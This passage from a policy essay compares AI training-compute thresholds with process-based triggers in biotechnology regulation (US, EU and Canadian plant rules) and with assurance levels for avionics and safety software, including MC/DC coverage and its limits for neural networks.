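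Ord thinks that adding inference compute to the count would change what the threshold regulates. Training compute is a property of the model, but inference compute depends on how each user runs it, so the developer can't report it before release. Capability test results also vary with how much inference the testers allow. He suggests a two-part threshold, with one line at 10^26 FLOP and a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to make good use of long inference. This would cover more of the models it should, but regulators would have to decide which forms of training qualify, and he admits that the rule would be less clear-cut.

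Training-compute thresholds work better when developers use inference during training, for instance by having a model use a lot of compute on difficult problems and then training a new model on its best solutions. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including the samples a developer throws away. If a company generates 100 solutions and keeps 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

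Ord wrote early in 2025, when reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were bringing disappointing gains. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have placed the weaker one higher. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so its estimate is better evidence that compute sometimes fails to track capability than that it no longer does.

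*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from September, finds that no existing threshold regime attaches an obligation to inference. It compares only the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary approach, but California and New York also define their frontier models by training compute, so including them would probably not change the result. Inference cannot put a model into the European tier, but once a model is there, its provider must assess and reduce risks for as long as the model is in use, and those risks can include what users achieve with heavy inference.

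### Thresholds as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends compute as a first filter. Regulators use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then rely on capability tests and other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful pre-screen that cannot govern what happens after training.

This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the second stage can release them. It does little to address the four routes, because models that the threshold misses never reach the second stage.

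Lowering the threshold would help. The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP already works a little like this, because developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that officials can request. But Pistillo and Villalobos count hundreds of models above 10^23, too many to watch for unusual amounts of inference. The European Commission also notes that developers of free, open-source models below the systemic-risk tier don't have to keep this documentation.

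The filter defence therefore still justifies a regulator's attention to any company that spends $100 million on a training run, whatever the result. But it no longer gives much reason to assume that models below the threshold are safe.

### Designating models below the threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can place a model below the compute threshold in the systemic-risk tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include benchmark results and the number of business users as well as compute. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps.

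Designation works against all four routes because officials can look at what a model does, however its developer made it. It is legally the strongest of the replies but has a practical weakness. Developers must give notice of a model above 10^25 FLOP but not of one below it, even if it turns out to be as capable as the best models. Officials or the panel have to notice such a model themselves, and the duties that come with designation begin only when the Commission tells the developer of its decision. A model that combines distillation with long inference could be in use for months before then.

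According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report of an internal note, the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Officials would need those criteria to designate a model with systemic risk that falls below the compute threshold.

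### Amending the number

The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, and lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators.

So far the pressure has been to raise the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Around 20 models appeared to be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens more to cross that level within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

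Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would fix one error, because the tier would no longer cover mid-sized models that have fallen behind the frontier. But it would make another error worse by letting a developer train a base model with ten times as much compute, then improve it with inference, and still stay below the threshold. This seems to fit Schauer's point that it is easier to make exceptions to a rule than to extend it.

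Updating the compute threshold can correct for gradual change, such as steady gains in efficiency, if the Commission does it every year or two. But a compute threshold can't separate two models with the same training compute when one is much better at using compute at inference. The power to add benchmarks is more promising here, because it would let the Commission presume high capability from test results.

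### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose the more radical step of applying the main duties to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, regardless of how much compute any particular model used. A company would remain covered if it moved its budget from training to inference, or from one large model to several distilled ones. Regulators could also look at risks that aren't tied to a single released model, such as weak security or the use of powerful systems inside the company.

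California's SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. The law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the revenue test determines which of them bear the fullest duties. A rich company whose models all stay below that number is outside the law, so SB 53 has the same gaps as other compute thresholds.

A pure company trigger would deal well with inference scaling by the largest developers, who are currently also the most likely to build the most capable systems. It works worst where capable models become cheap to build. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a small model that a team of six at Microsoft trained on the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Any spending threshold would cover Microsoft. But six people at a start-up could do similar work on a freely available model, and neither their company's budget nor their training compute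 would bring them to a regulator's attention.

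## Tiers set by how an organism was modified

Biotechnology regulators were using laboratory techniques as triggers decades before anyone proposed using training compute, and several new techniques have appeared since. These triggers are called process-based because they depend on how an organism was made. A product-based trigger depends on what the organism is like, for example whether it tolerates a weedkiller. American and European regulators both began with process-based rules for plants. New techniques then let developers in the United States make plants that fell outside the rules, while in the European Union they produced plants that fell under rules designed for something else.

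### Plant pests in the United States

In 1986 the US government divided oversight of genetic engineering among three agencies, which were to work under existing statutes. The Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) had power over plant pests, which are organisms that injure or sicken plants. Its 1987 rules (7 CFR part 340) therefore covered an engineered plant if the developer had used a plant pest to make it.

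At the time, this trigger covered most engineered plants. According to Scientific American's *USDA Denies It Can Cut Genetically Modified Grass*, developers used *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to carry new genes into a plant's cells, and DNA from plant viruses to switch those genes on. The trigger mainly identified plants that had been engineered. It was little help in judging the finished plant, because a maize plant doesn't become a pest just because a bacterium once carried a gene into it.

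Developers later found ways to modify plants without using plant pests. A gene gun fires DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells, which makes the bacterium unnecessary, and genome sequencing revealed switches in plants' own DNA that could replace the viral ones. The Scotts Miracle-Gro Company used both techniques to make a Kentucky bluegrass that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, then asked APHIS to confirm that the grass was not regulated. APHIS agreed in *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011). Scotts had used no plant pests, so the agency had no reason to believe that the grass was one.

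The agency decided in a companion notice not to apply its noxious weed rules either. In January 2012 Scotts wrote again, this time about a second glyphosate-tolerant bluegrass made by the same methods, and announced field trials for that spring.

A gene for glyphosate tolerance makes a grass harder to kill whether a bacterium or a metal particle delivered it, but only using the bacterium would have triggered a review. The change in method therefore avoided a review while making no obvious difference to the risk. None of this shows that the bluegrass was dangerous.

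Gene editing widened the gap because an edited plant need not contain any DNA from a pest. Editing tools cut the plant's DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair of the cut leaves a small change. By 2017 APHIS was warning that potentially harmful plants might "entirely escape regulation", and it called its definition of an engineered organism both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It also worried that developers were increasingly working with plants that were already weedy.

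### The 2020 rule and its annulment

Replacing the trigger took APHIS sixteen years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) traces the attempts. APHIS announced a review in 2004 and proposed new rules in 2008, but received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another version in January 2017 and withdrew that in November. The rule it adopted in May 2020, known as SECURE, was based on the plant's properties instead of the method used to produce it.

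SECURE exempted engineered plants that conventional breeding could have produced. It also exempted plants if APHIS had already found no plant-pest risk in the same combination of species, trait and mechanism of action (the biochemical process by which the genetic material produces the trait). By late 2024, the rule had exempted at least 99 new plants.

Farming and food-safety groups sued, and in December 2024 the court annulled the whole rule for two reasons. APHIS had argued in 2008 and 2017 that it needed to check engineered plants for weediness as well as plant-pest risk, then left this out of the 2020 rule without addressing its earlier concerns. It had also defended the exemption for conventional-type plants by citing a 1989 report in which the National Research Council considered the risks of conventional breeding manageable. But it had not responded to a 2002 study in which the National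 Academy of Sciences rejected the assumption that all conventionally bred crops carry acceptable risks.

The court accepted the exemption for familiar combinations because APHIS had acknowledged the evidence against that exemption and answered it with thirty years of its own risk assessments. The court did not rule that APHIS must regulate by technique, so a better-explained product-based rule might survive.

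For now, though, the annulment has brought back the old trigger. Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the Department of Agriculture had listed an interim replacement for publication during the year. In May, USDA stated in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) that decades of experience had revealed no materially different risks from engineered plants and microorganisms, and asked whether APHIS should continue to treat them separately. But according to Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026), developers were still filing petitions under the old rules in November. One company was seeking to have a soybean that produces cow's milk proteins released from those rules.

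### Synthetic DNA in American laboratories

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) closed a similar gap more easily. Its biosafety guidelines apply to institutions it funds for certain kinds of genetic research. An experiment's containment level depends largely on how dangerous the organism is, but the technique determines whether the guidelines apply.

The guidelines originally covered recombinant DNA, defined as molecules built outside living cells by joining pieces of DNA to other DNA that can replicate in a cell. As chemical synthesis improved, a researcher could have a machine synthesize a complete viral genome, arguably without joining DNA in the sense the definition required. The definition also covered only DNA, although many dangerous viruses have RNA genomes.

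An amendment that took effect in March 2013 extended the guidelines to synthetic nucleic acids, including both DNA and RNA. The new definition covers molecules synthesised or amplified by chemical or other means, so it also covers those made by a new kind of synthesis machine.

On its own, this wording would have covered much harmless work, because laboratories routinely order short strands of synthetic DNA. NIH therefore exempted synthetic molecules that can't replicate in a living cell or produce anything that can, aren't designed to insert themselves into DNA, and don't make a toxin that kills vertebrates at very low doses. These conditions concern what a molecule can do, so they remain useful however it was made.

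Even the amended trigger depends on technique. A scientist might make a virus more transmissible by passing it from animal to animal and selecting the strains that spread best. If the work involves no recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, these guidelines don't apply, and any oversight has to come from other rules.

### Mutagenesis in the European Union

The European Union's Directive 2001/18 requires developers to get authorisation before releasing a genetically modified organism (GMO). It exempts organisms made by mutagenesis, which in 2001 mostly meant breeders' decades-old practice of exposing seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals and selecting useful plants from the random results.

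Gene editing can also cause mutations without adding foreign genes, so developers could argue that the exemption covered it. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups disagreed, and a French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2018, the Court of Justice held in case C-528/16 that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. It relied on a passage in the directive's preamble that limits the exemption to methods with a long safety record. It also reasoned that the new techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes and could produce modified varieties much faster than the older techniques.

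The American rules covered plants made with listed organisms, so by default they did not apply to a new method. The European directive, as the Court read it, applies to a new method until legislators exempt it. This protects against unknown hazards, but a plant with one small, deliberate edit needed a full GMO authorisation, while a plant with many random mutations from radiation needed none. In a 2021 study, the European Commission concluded that the GMO rules were not fit for regulating plants made by certain new techniques, and that their demands could be disproportionate or inadequate.

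### Two categories and a count

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, or by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA that breeders could already have introduced by crossing related plants. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The older GMO rules cover these plants until then, and will continue to cover plants that contain genes from species they can't be crossed with.

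A category 1 plant is one that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding, and officials will treat it much like a conventional plant. For targeted mutagenesis, the test is numerical:

- Each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, while deletions may be of any size.
- Each protein-coding sequence may contain at most three of these changes.
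- The plant may contain at most 20 changes for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes.

The overall limit rises with the number of chromosome sets, so a plant with two sets may have up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, up to 120. Changes made by cisgenesis count toward this limit and are also subject to separate rules on type.

A plant that passes this test still can't enter category 1 if its developer intended it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Any plant within the regulation's scope that isn't in category 1 is in category 2. Category 2 plants still need authorisation, risk assessment and GMO labelling, although assessors can adjust how much information they ask for.

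The rules still depend partly on how a plant was made, although the law firm Osborne Clarke describes the change as a move to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead. Developers can use the new route only for plants made with the two named groups of techniques. A category 1 plant also needs an official declaration, its seeds must carry a label, and organic farmers can't use it. None of these rules apply to a conventionally bred plant with identical DNA.

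### Is the count another proxy?

The count rests on the assumptions that a plant with few enough small changes resembles something conventional breeding could produce, and that such a plant is about as risky as a conventionally bred one. Training-compute thresholds rest on similar reasoning, since they use compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for danger.

The regulation's case for the resemblance is that mutations of similar types and sizes occur in nature and in conventional breeding. This is a good argument about each change taken separately, but a weaker one about twenty changes that a developer chose and put into the same plant. Random mutagenesis may well cause more than twenty mutations, but a breeder would be extremely unlikely to get the twenty she wanted. Counting the changes largely leaves out this difference, which may be the main thing that distinguishes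 the new techniques.

If a breeder crosses two category 1 plants by conventional means, the offspring stay in category 1 without another check. As written, the text seems to allow this even if the offspring's combined changes exceed the limit for an edited plant.

The assumption about risk is more doubtful. Changing a single nucleotide can make some crops tolerate a herbicide, while a much larger change may have no noticeable effect. The legislators evidently knew that the count could not deal with this, since they excluded herbicide tolerance and insecticide production separately. They acknowledge in the preamble that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", but the exclusion covers only plants made with the new techniques.

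According to the preamble, verifying a plant's category is a technical procedure that involves no risk assessment. So membership of category 1 can at best support the conclusion that a plant is no riskier than a comparable conventional one, not that it is safe. The National Academy of Sciences' objection to the American exemption applies here too, because conventional breeding sometimes produces harmful plants. European officials can reply that category 1 plants remain subject to ordinary seed and food law, including a risk assessment for foods whose composition has changed significantly.

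The count has one advantage over training compute, in that it describes the finished product. Two editing tools that make the same change give the same count, even if one is more efficient. But the count would be of little use for a technique that altered the activity of a plant's genes without changing the DNA sequence.

The European Commission can update the criteria by delegated act, as it can with the compute threshold. According to the preamble, the updates are meant to reflect what scientists learn about the changes that occur naturally or through breeding. Evidence that plants below the limit cause harm would not obviously be a reason to lower the limit, unless it also showed that conventional breeding could not produce those plants.

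### Canada's novel traits

Canada uses a product-based trigger. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency must authorise the release of a "plant with a novel trait", broadly one with a new characteristic that is absent from established cultivated populations of that species in Canada and could affect the environment. This applies whether the developer introduced the trait by genetic engineering, chemical mutagenesis or ordinary crossing. For example, Canadian officials have assessed herbicide-tolerant wheat made by chemical mutagenesis, a technique that the European directive exempts.

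The table applies the different triggers to plants with the same trait, herbicide tolerance. It assumes that "foreign" genes come from species the plant can't be crossed with.

| How the developer introduced the tolerance | US plant-pest rules, late 2026 | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign gene carried in by *Agrobacterium* | Regulated | GMO rules | GMO rules | Assessed if the trait is novel |
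| Foreign gene from a gene gun, no plant-pest DNA | Normally outside | GMO rules | GMO rules | Assessed if the trait is novel |
| Small edit, no plant-pest material | Normally outside | GMO rules | Category 2 | Assessed if the trait is novel |
| Older chemical mutagenesis | Outside | Exempt | Exempt | Assessed if the trait is novel |

Only Canada treats all four plants alike. Its trigger is therefore much less likely to fail when a new technique appears, and it also accounts for the possible harms of conventional breeding.

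Novelty is still a proxy for risk, however, since a new trait can be harmless and a familiar one can cause problems. Developers also have to judge whether a trait is novel enough, and its potential effect on the environment large enough, to need authorisation. This is harder than checking whether they used a particular bacterium, and in 2023 the agency published new guidance to help them. The Canadian approach also depends on assessors knowing which traits to look at. If a new technique caused unexpected changes elsewhere in the plant, a trigger based on the intended trait might miss them.

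### The case for asking about the technique

That possibility is the best reason to keep technique as a trigger. When a method is new, nobody has a record of what goes wrong, so regulators don't yet know which traits or side effects matter. In a 2002 study, the National Academy of Sciences called genetic engineering "both a useful and justifiable regulatory trigger" because it found no scientific basis for excluding any engineered organism before an initial review.

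The same study concluded that engineering presents no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding. These two positions are compatible because technique can be a reason to take a first look at a plant even if the plant's traits should determine what happens next. After three decades of assessments, APHIS considered the introduced trait the most reliable sign of possible harm to other plants.

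If regulators are cautious about a technique because it is unfamiliar, they should become less cautious as they gain experience with it. That can take a long time once the technique is written into law. The new EU rules, for example, will apply ten years after the Court's ruling. Unfamiliarity also does not justify the American plant-pest trigger, which continued to cover *Agrobacterium*, the method regulators knew best, while newer methods fell outside it.

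The other argument is traceability. Some farmers and consumers want to avoid engineered crops whatever their risk, and farmers can lose money if pollen from a neighbour's field reaches theirs. The American court let the case against SECURE go ahead partly because organic and other non-engineered farms faced such costs. Under a purely product-based rule, these people might have no way to know which seeds to avoid.

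Inspectors cannot always tell from the finished plant which technique was used to modify it. The EU's network of GMO laboratories found that no analytical method can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA, so inspectors would have to rely on records kept by developers and seed companies. One usual reason for naming a method is that inspectors can easily verify it, and that reason does not apply to these plants.

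Traceability also doesn't require a separate risk tier. The EU will list category 1 plants in a public database and require labels on their seeds, while exempting them from GMO risk assessment. Organic farmers can use the labels to avoid edited seed without anyone having to claim it is more dangerous.

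## Software levels earned by prescribed kinds of evidence

Software assessors have no measurement of a finished program comparable to sequencing a plant and counting its edits, because a program that has run perfectly for a year may still contain a fault that a new input will trigger. They have therefore graded critical software mostly by the evidence its developers produce while building and checking it. In these levels, the method appears in the evidence requirements, which assume that people write the software line by line.

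### Aviation's levels A to E

Engineers set the level of a piece of software according to what would happen to the aircraft if the function it supports failed. DO-178B, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 1992, gave developers a list of objectives for each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage the tests had to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 66 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
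| B | Hazardous | 65 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 57 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code reviews, testing and version control. At higher levels, more of them require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking. Verifysoft's *DO-178B Certifications for avionics software with Testwell CTC++ Test Coverage Analyzer*, a page from a test-tool vendor, lists independent checks for every kind of coverage at Level A but for none at Level C.

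Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Tests achieve statement coverage if they run every statement, and decision coverage if they make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Under DO-178B, engineers write their tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage. Code that the tests didn't run may point to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for.

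The trigger for these levels does not depend on the technology, since a failure that brings down an aircraft is catastrophic whatever kind of software caused it. Regulators accepted DO-178B as one means of compliance, and its text allowed alternative methods such as mathematical proof. But an applicant with an alternative had to persuade the authority that it was good enough. According to *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015), complying with DO-178B was for about two decades the primary way to get software approved for commercial aircraft.

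### Safety integrity levels and their technique tables

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in places such as factories and chemical plants, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target failure rate. For a system that works continuously, SIL 1 allows between 10^-6 and 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 10^-9 and 10^-8.

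Engineers can estimate how often a hardware part will wear out, but software fails when an input triggers a mistake already in the code. IEC 61508 therefore lists software techniques in tables. At each level, it marks a technique as highly recommended, recommended, or not recommended, or gives no recommendation for or against it. In the 2010 edition, tests that run every statement are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended above it. The strictest coverage test, MC/DC, is recommended at SIL 1 to 3 and highly recommended at SIL 4.

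These marks are not absolute, but a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to justify the choice to the assessor. The tables therefore leave more room for new methods than a fixed list would. They also rest on a large, unstated assumption that the developer's techniques produce the failure rate claimed for the level, and nobody measures whether they do.

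### The strictest coverage test

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) deals with decisions that combine several conditions. Suppose a program opens a valve if "(A and B) or C" is true. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
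| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, and the result changes with it. The same is true of B between tests 1 and 3, and of C between tests 3 and 4. Testing every combination would take eight tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests for MC/DC.

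Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage. If a programmer forgot both B and C and wrote a program that opens the valve whenever A is true, the program would pass those two tests but fail test 3.

Even MC/DC misses some simple mistakes. If the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "A and (B or C)", the program still gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC coverage of the faulty code. Changing test 4 so that A is also false would reveal the mistake. That test is also acceptable under a common variant called masking MC/DC, which lets other conditions change as long as they can't affect the result, so two sets of tests can both achieve full coverage when only one of them finds the fault.

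NASA defends 100% MC/DC for its own safety-critical software as a necessary step towards the highest confidence. But Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Developers therefore have a reason to look for code that is easier to cover.

### The same program with different coverage

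Splitting a complicated decision into simple ones is one way to make coverage easier. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2008) gives the example "(A or B) and C". A programmer can write this as one expression, or store the result of "A or B" in a variable X and then compute "X and C", and both versions always give the same answer.

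Four tests in which A, B and C are true-false-false, false-true-false, false-false-true and true-true-true give full MC/DC coverage of the split version, because X takes the required values in the first statement and the tests fully exercise the second. But in the two tests where only A or only B makes X true, C is false, so the final result is false whatever X is. Rajan and colleagues count only 33% coverage for the same tests on the single expression.

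The lost coverage can let errors through. If the correct program was "(A and B) and C" and someone typed "or" by mistake, these four tests would miss the error, but any test set with full MC/DC on the single expression would catch it.

To see how large the effect is in practice, Rajan and colleagues tested six industrial-size civil avionics systems and two toy examples. Three of the avionics systems came from software that manages cockpit displays and three from flight guidance, and most were production systems or close to it. For each system, they produced a split version and a combined version from the same model. They used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states, to generate tests with the highest achievable coverage of the split version. They then removed redundant tests, ran the rest on the combined version, and compared the coverage with the highest that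 any tests could achieve there.

| System | Tests that covered the split version | Share of achievable coverage on the combined version | Tests needed for the combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 18 | 87.9% | 29 |
| Display manager 2 | 39 | 66.9% | 88 |
| Display manager 3 | 23 | 13.6% | 463 |
| Flight guidance prototype | 75 | 80.2% | 166 |
| Lateral guidance | 52 | 88.3% | 77 |
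| Vertical guidance | 235 | 86.3% | 285 |
| Wheel brake (toy) | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Sensor voter (toy) | 10 | 98.6% | 12 |

Coverage fell by an average of 29.5% across the six industrial systems. Without the third display manager, which consists almost entirely of complicated true-or-false logic, the average fall would be about 18%. Coverage fell in all six systems, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest the test can produce with six pairs. This is fairly strong evidence that coverage falls, but the typical size of the fall remains uncertain.

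The toy examples hardly changed because their decisions were already simple. Rajan and colleagues see this as a reason not to draw conclusions from such examples.

Lower coverage doesn't by itself prove that tests miss more faults, and the earlier 2008 experiment didn't count faults. Whalen, Heimdahl and colleagues (2008) counted them on five industrial systems in a follow-up, *On MC/DC and Implementation Structure*. They again found MC/DC highly sensitive to structure and concluded that assessors would do better to measure it on the combined version. In *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Whalen, Gay and colleagues later found that the value of MC/DC tests also depends heavily on which program variables the testers watch.

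Programmers also split decisions in good faith, for clarity and speed, and graphical modelling tools split them automatically. In Simulink, for example, engineers draw a system as connected blocks, each of which performs one simple logical operation. Rajan and colleagues worried about proposals to measure coverage on such models instead of on the code, because every decision in the model is simple and MC/DC is weakest on simple decisions.

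Automatic test generation causes a related problem. Coverage was informative because engineers wrote tests from the requirements and then discovered what they had missed. If a tool generates inputs purely to raise the score, full coverage no longer indicates that anyone thought carefully about the requirements, so better tools can weaken the evidence even when the software hasn't changed. Gay, Staats and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* that powerful generators make it tempting to produce tests this way.

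### Coverage of a neural network

This weakness is most extreme in a neural network. The network's code is usually a short set of loops that multiply inputs by weights, add up the results and apply a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Its response to a picture of a runway depends on the weights, which are data to the program and may number in the millions.

This code is easy to cover with tests. The only decision inside the main loop might be whether a sum is negative. Because that decision has a single condition, MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage. One picture normally produces both negative and positive sums, so it can exercise every statement and decision in the loop.

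If someone then replaces the trained weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise a runway, but the same picture will almost certainly give full coverage again. Full coverage therefore provides no evidence about what the network has learned.

The scrambled network would still fail the tests that the rest of DO-178B requires, which are written from the network's requirements. But if the trained network misclassifies a wet road at dusk as a runway, and no test includes such a road, the coverage report will not reveal the gap. In ordinary code, a special case for wet roads would probably have its own branch, and an engineer would see that no test had reached it.

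DO-178B also expects developers of the most critical software to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can say which requirement a particular neural network weight serves.

### What DO-178C changed

RTCA published DO-178C in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. By then, developers were using several techniques that the 1992 text had barely considered. The new edition kept the five levels, the purpose and most of the objectives. It came with separate documents that explain how to apply them to particular techniques.

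DO-331 covers model-based development. Engineers who express a design as a model may check some properties by simulating it, and the supplement adds objectives for establishing that the simulation is trustworthy. DO-332 covers object-oriented programming, in which one component can replace another of a related type while the program runs. Testing the original component gives little evidence about its replacement, so developers must show that the replacement behaves acceptably wherever the program might use it.

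DO-333, on formal methods, goes furthest. A mathematical proof can cover all possible inputs without running the code, so there are no executed branches to measure. Developers who replace tests with proofs for part of the software don't have to measure structural coverage there. Instead, they have to show that each requirement is fully covered, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or functions. Structural coverage was meant to help show these same things. A fourth document, DO-330, sets out how far developers may trust the tools they use.

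RTCA thus mostly fixed the objectives and let the means vary, so a new technique can get its own supplement without any change to the definition of Level A. One exception is MC/DC, which is itself listed as an objective at Level A. A developer who uses ordinary testing therefore can't replace it with something more informative just by showing that the purpose is met. Rajan and colleagues had suggested two remedies, a measure that doesn't depend on the program's structure and a standard way to arrange code before measuring it, but DO-178C adopted neither.

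More recent proposals name fewer techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for future American certification. Developers would have to show that the specification captures what people need, that the software meets the specification, and that anything extra in the software does no unacceptable harm. For less dangerous systems, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) presents a draft that sets minimum processes for software in some drones and similar aircraft without prescribing detailed development methods. (EUROCAE is RTCA's European counterpart.)

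The three properties could apply unchanged to a neural network, but the third would be very hard to show for a network with millions of weights that nobody fully understands.

### Whether process evidence ever showed a failure rate

A catastrophic failure of an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. DO-178B does not claim that Level A software meets this target. It warns that developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers can't use levels in their calculations as they use failure rates for hardware. But the whole aircraft still has to meet the target, so engineers who install Level A software in a function that could bring the aircraft down are in effect treating the level as good enough.

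John McDermid, a software safety researcher at the University of York, argued in 2001 that although standards prescribed more techniques at higher levels, there was little evidence that software developed to a higher level failed correspondingly less often. The objection is even more serious for IEC 61508, which attaches numerical failure targets to its levels.

Holloway set out to reconstruct the argument implicit in DO-178C, because the earlier edition gave little or no explanation of how any objective contributed to safety. The standard aims to provide confidence that software performs its intended function, and its objectives mostly support the claim that the code meets its requirements. The engineers who wrote those requirements are largely responsible for whether they make the aircraft safe. On this reading, the levels grade confidence in correctness, and inferring a failure rate from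 them requires a further argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby start with the chance that the software has no faults at all, because testing alone can't establish such low failure rates in any feasible time. If reviews, analysis and the rest of the process make assessors 95% confident that there are no faults, testing can explore the remaining 5%, the possibility that faults exist. With no other information, software that has run for a number of hours without failure has about even odds of running for the same number again without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, with the prior confidence, the same failure-free hours support a prediction about ten times as long.

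An airline doesn't need evidence for the whole life of a fleet on the first day. If the fleet operates for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough, and the first year's service would then help support the second. Passengers in the early years face a higher estimated chance of failure per hour, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable because the estimate is low enough for the exposure at each stage.

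This argument gives process evidence a clear role, which McDermid's opponents had not done. But it relies on 95% confidence, and the mathematics doesn't show that meeting 66 objectives justifies that figure rather than 80% or 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby call their own allocation of failure rates to levels speculative. They suggest roughly 10^-6 for "modest" assurance and 10^-3 for "weak", and associate these with levels C and D in aviation and the lower SILs.

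The best support for the figure is the safety record. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its specification. The accidents they attribute to engineering came from problems in the requirements. They cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the risk that a single faulty sensor would make the flight control software push the nose down. The methods behind this record are fairly basic, mainly code reviews, automated analysis and testing.

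That is impressive evidence that aviation's practice works as a whole, but much weaker evidence that any single part does. Every Level A program had to meet the MC/DC objective, so there are no similar aircraft without it to compare. Airlines also report incidents, and regulators order repairs or ground a fleet, which improves the record regardless of what the testers measured. The record therefore doesn't resolve McDermid's doubt about the individual techniques, even if his opponents are right that the levels have served passengers well.

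The record comes from software that people wrote and could explain, so it gives little reason for 95% confidence that a function built with a neural network has no faults. Without that confidence, the tenfold gain from testing disappears too.

### New rules for machine learning

The software architecture table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI used for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. People often quote this entry as a ban on AI above the lowest level, but it concerns software that tries to repair its own errors while running. It does not address whether a network that recognises people near a machine could meet SIL 2, and it seems to apply to modern machine learning mostly because of how it is worded.

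ISO and IEC addressed the wider question in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing safety standards apply to it. Class I technology can follow those standards. The standards are not enough for Class II technology, but developers can identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, no such methods are known. The report also classifies AI by how people use it, for instance inside a safety function or only as a development tool.

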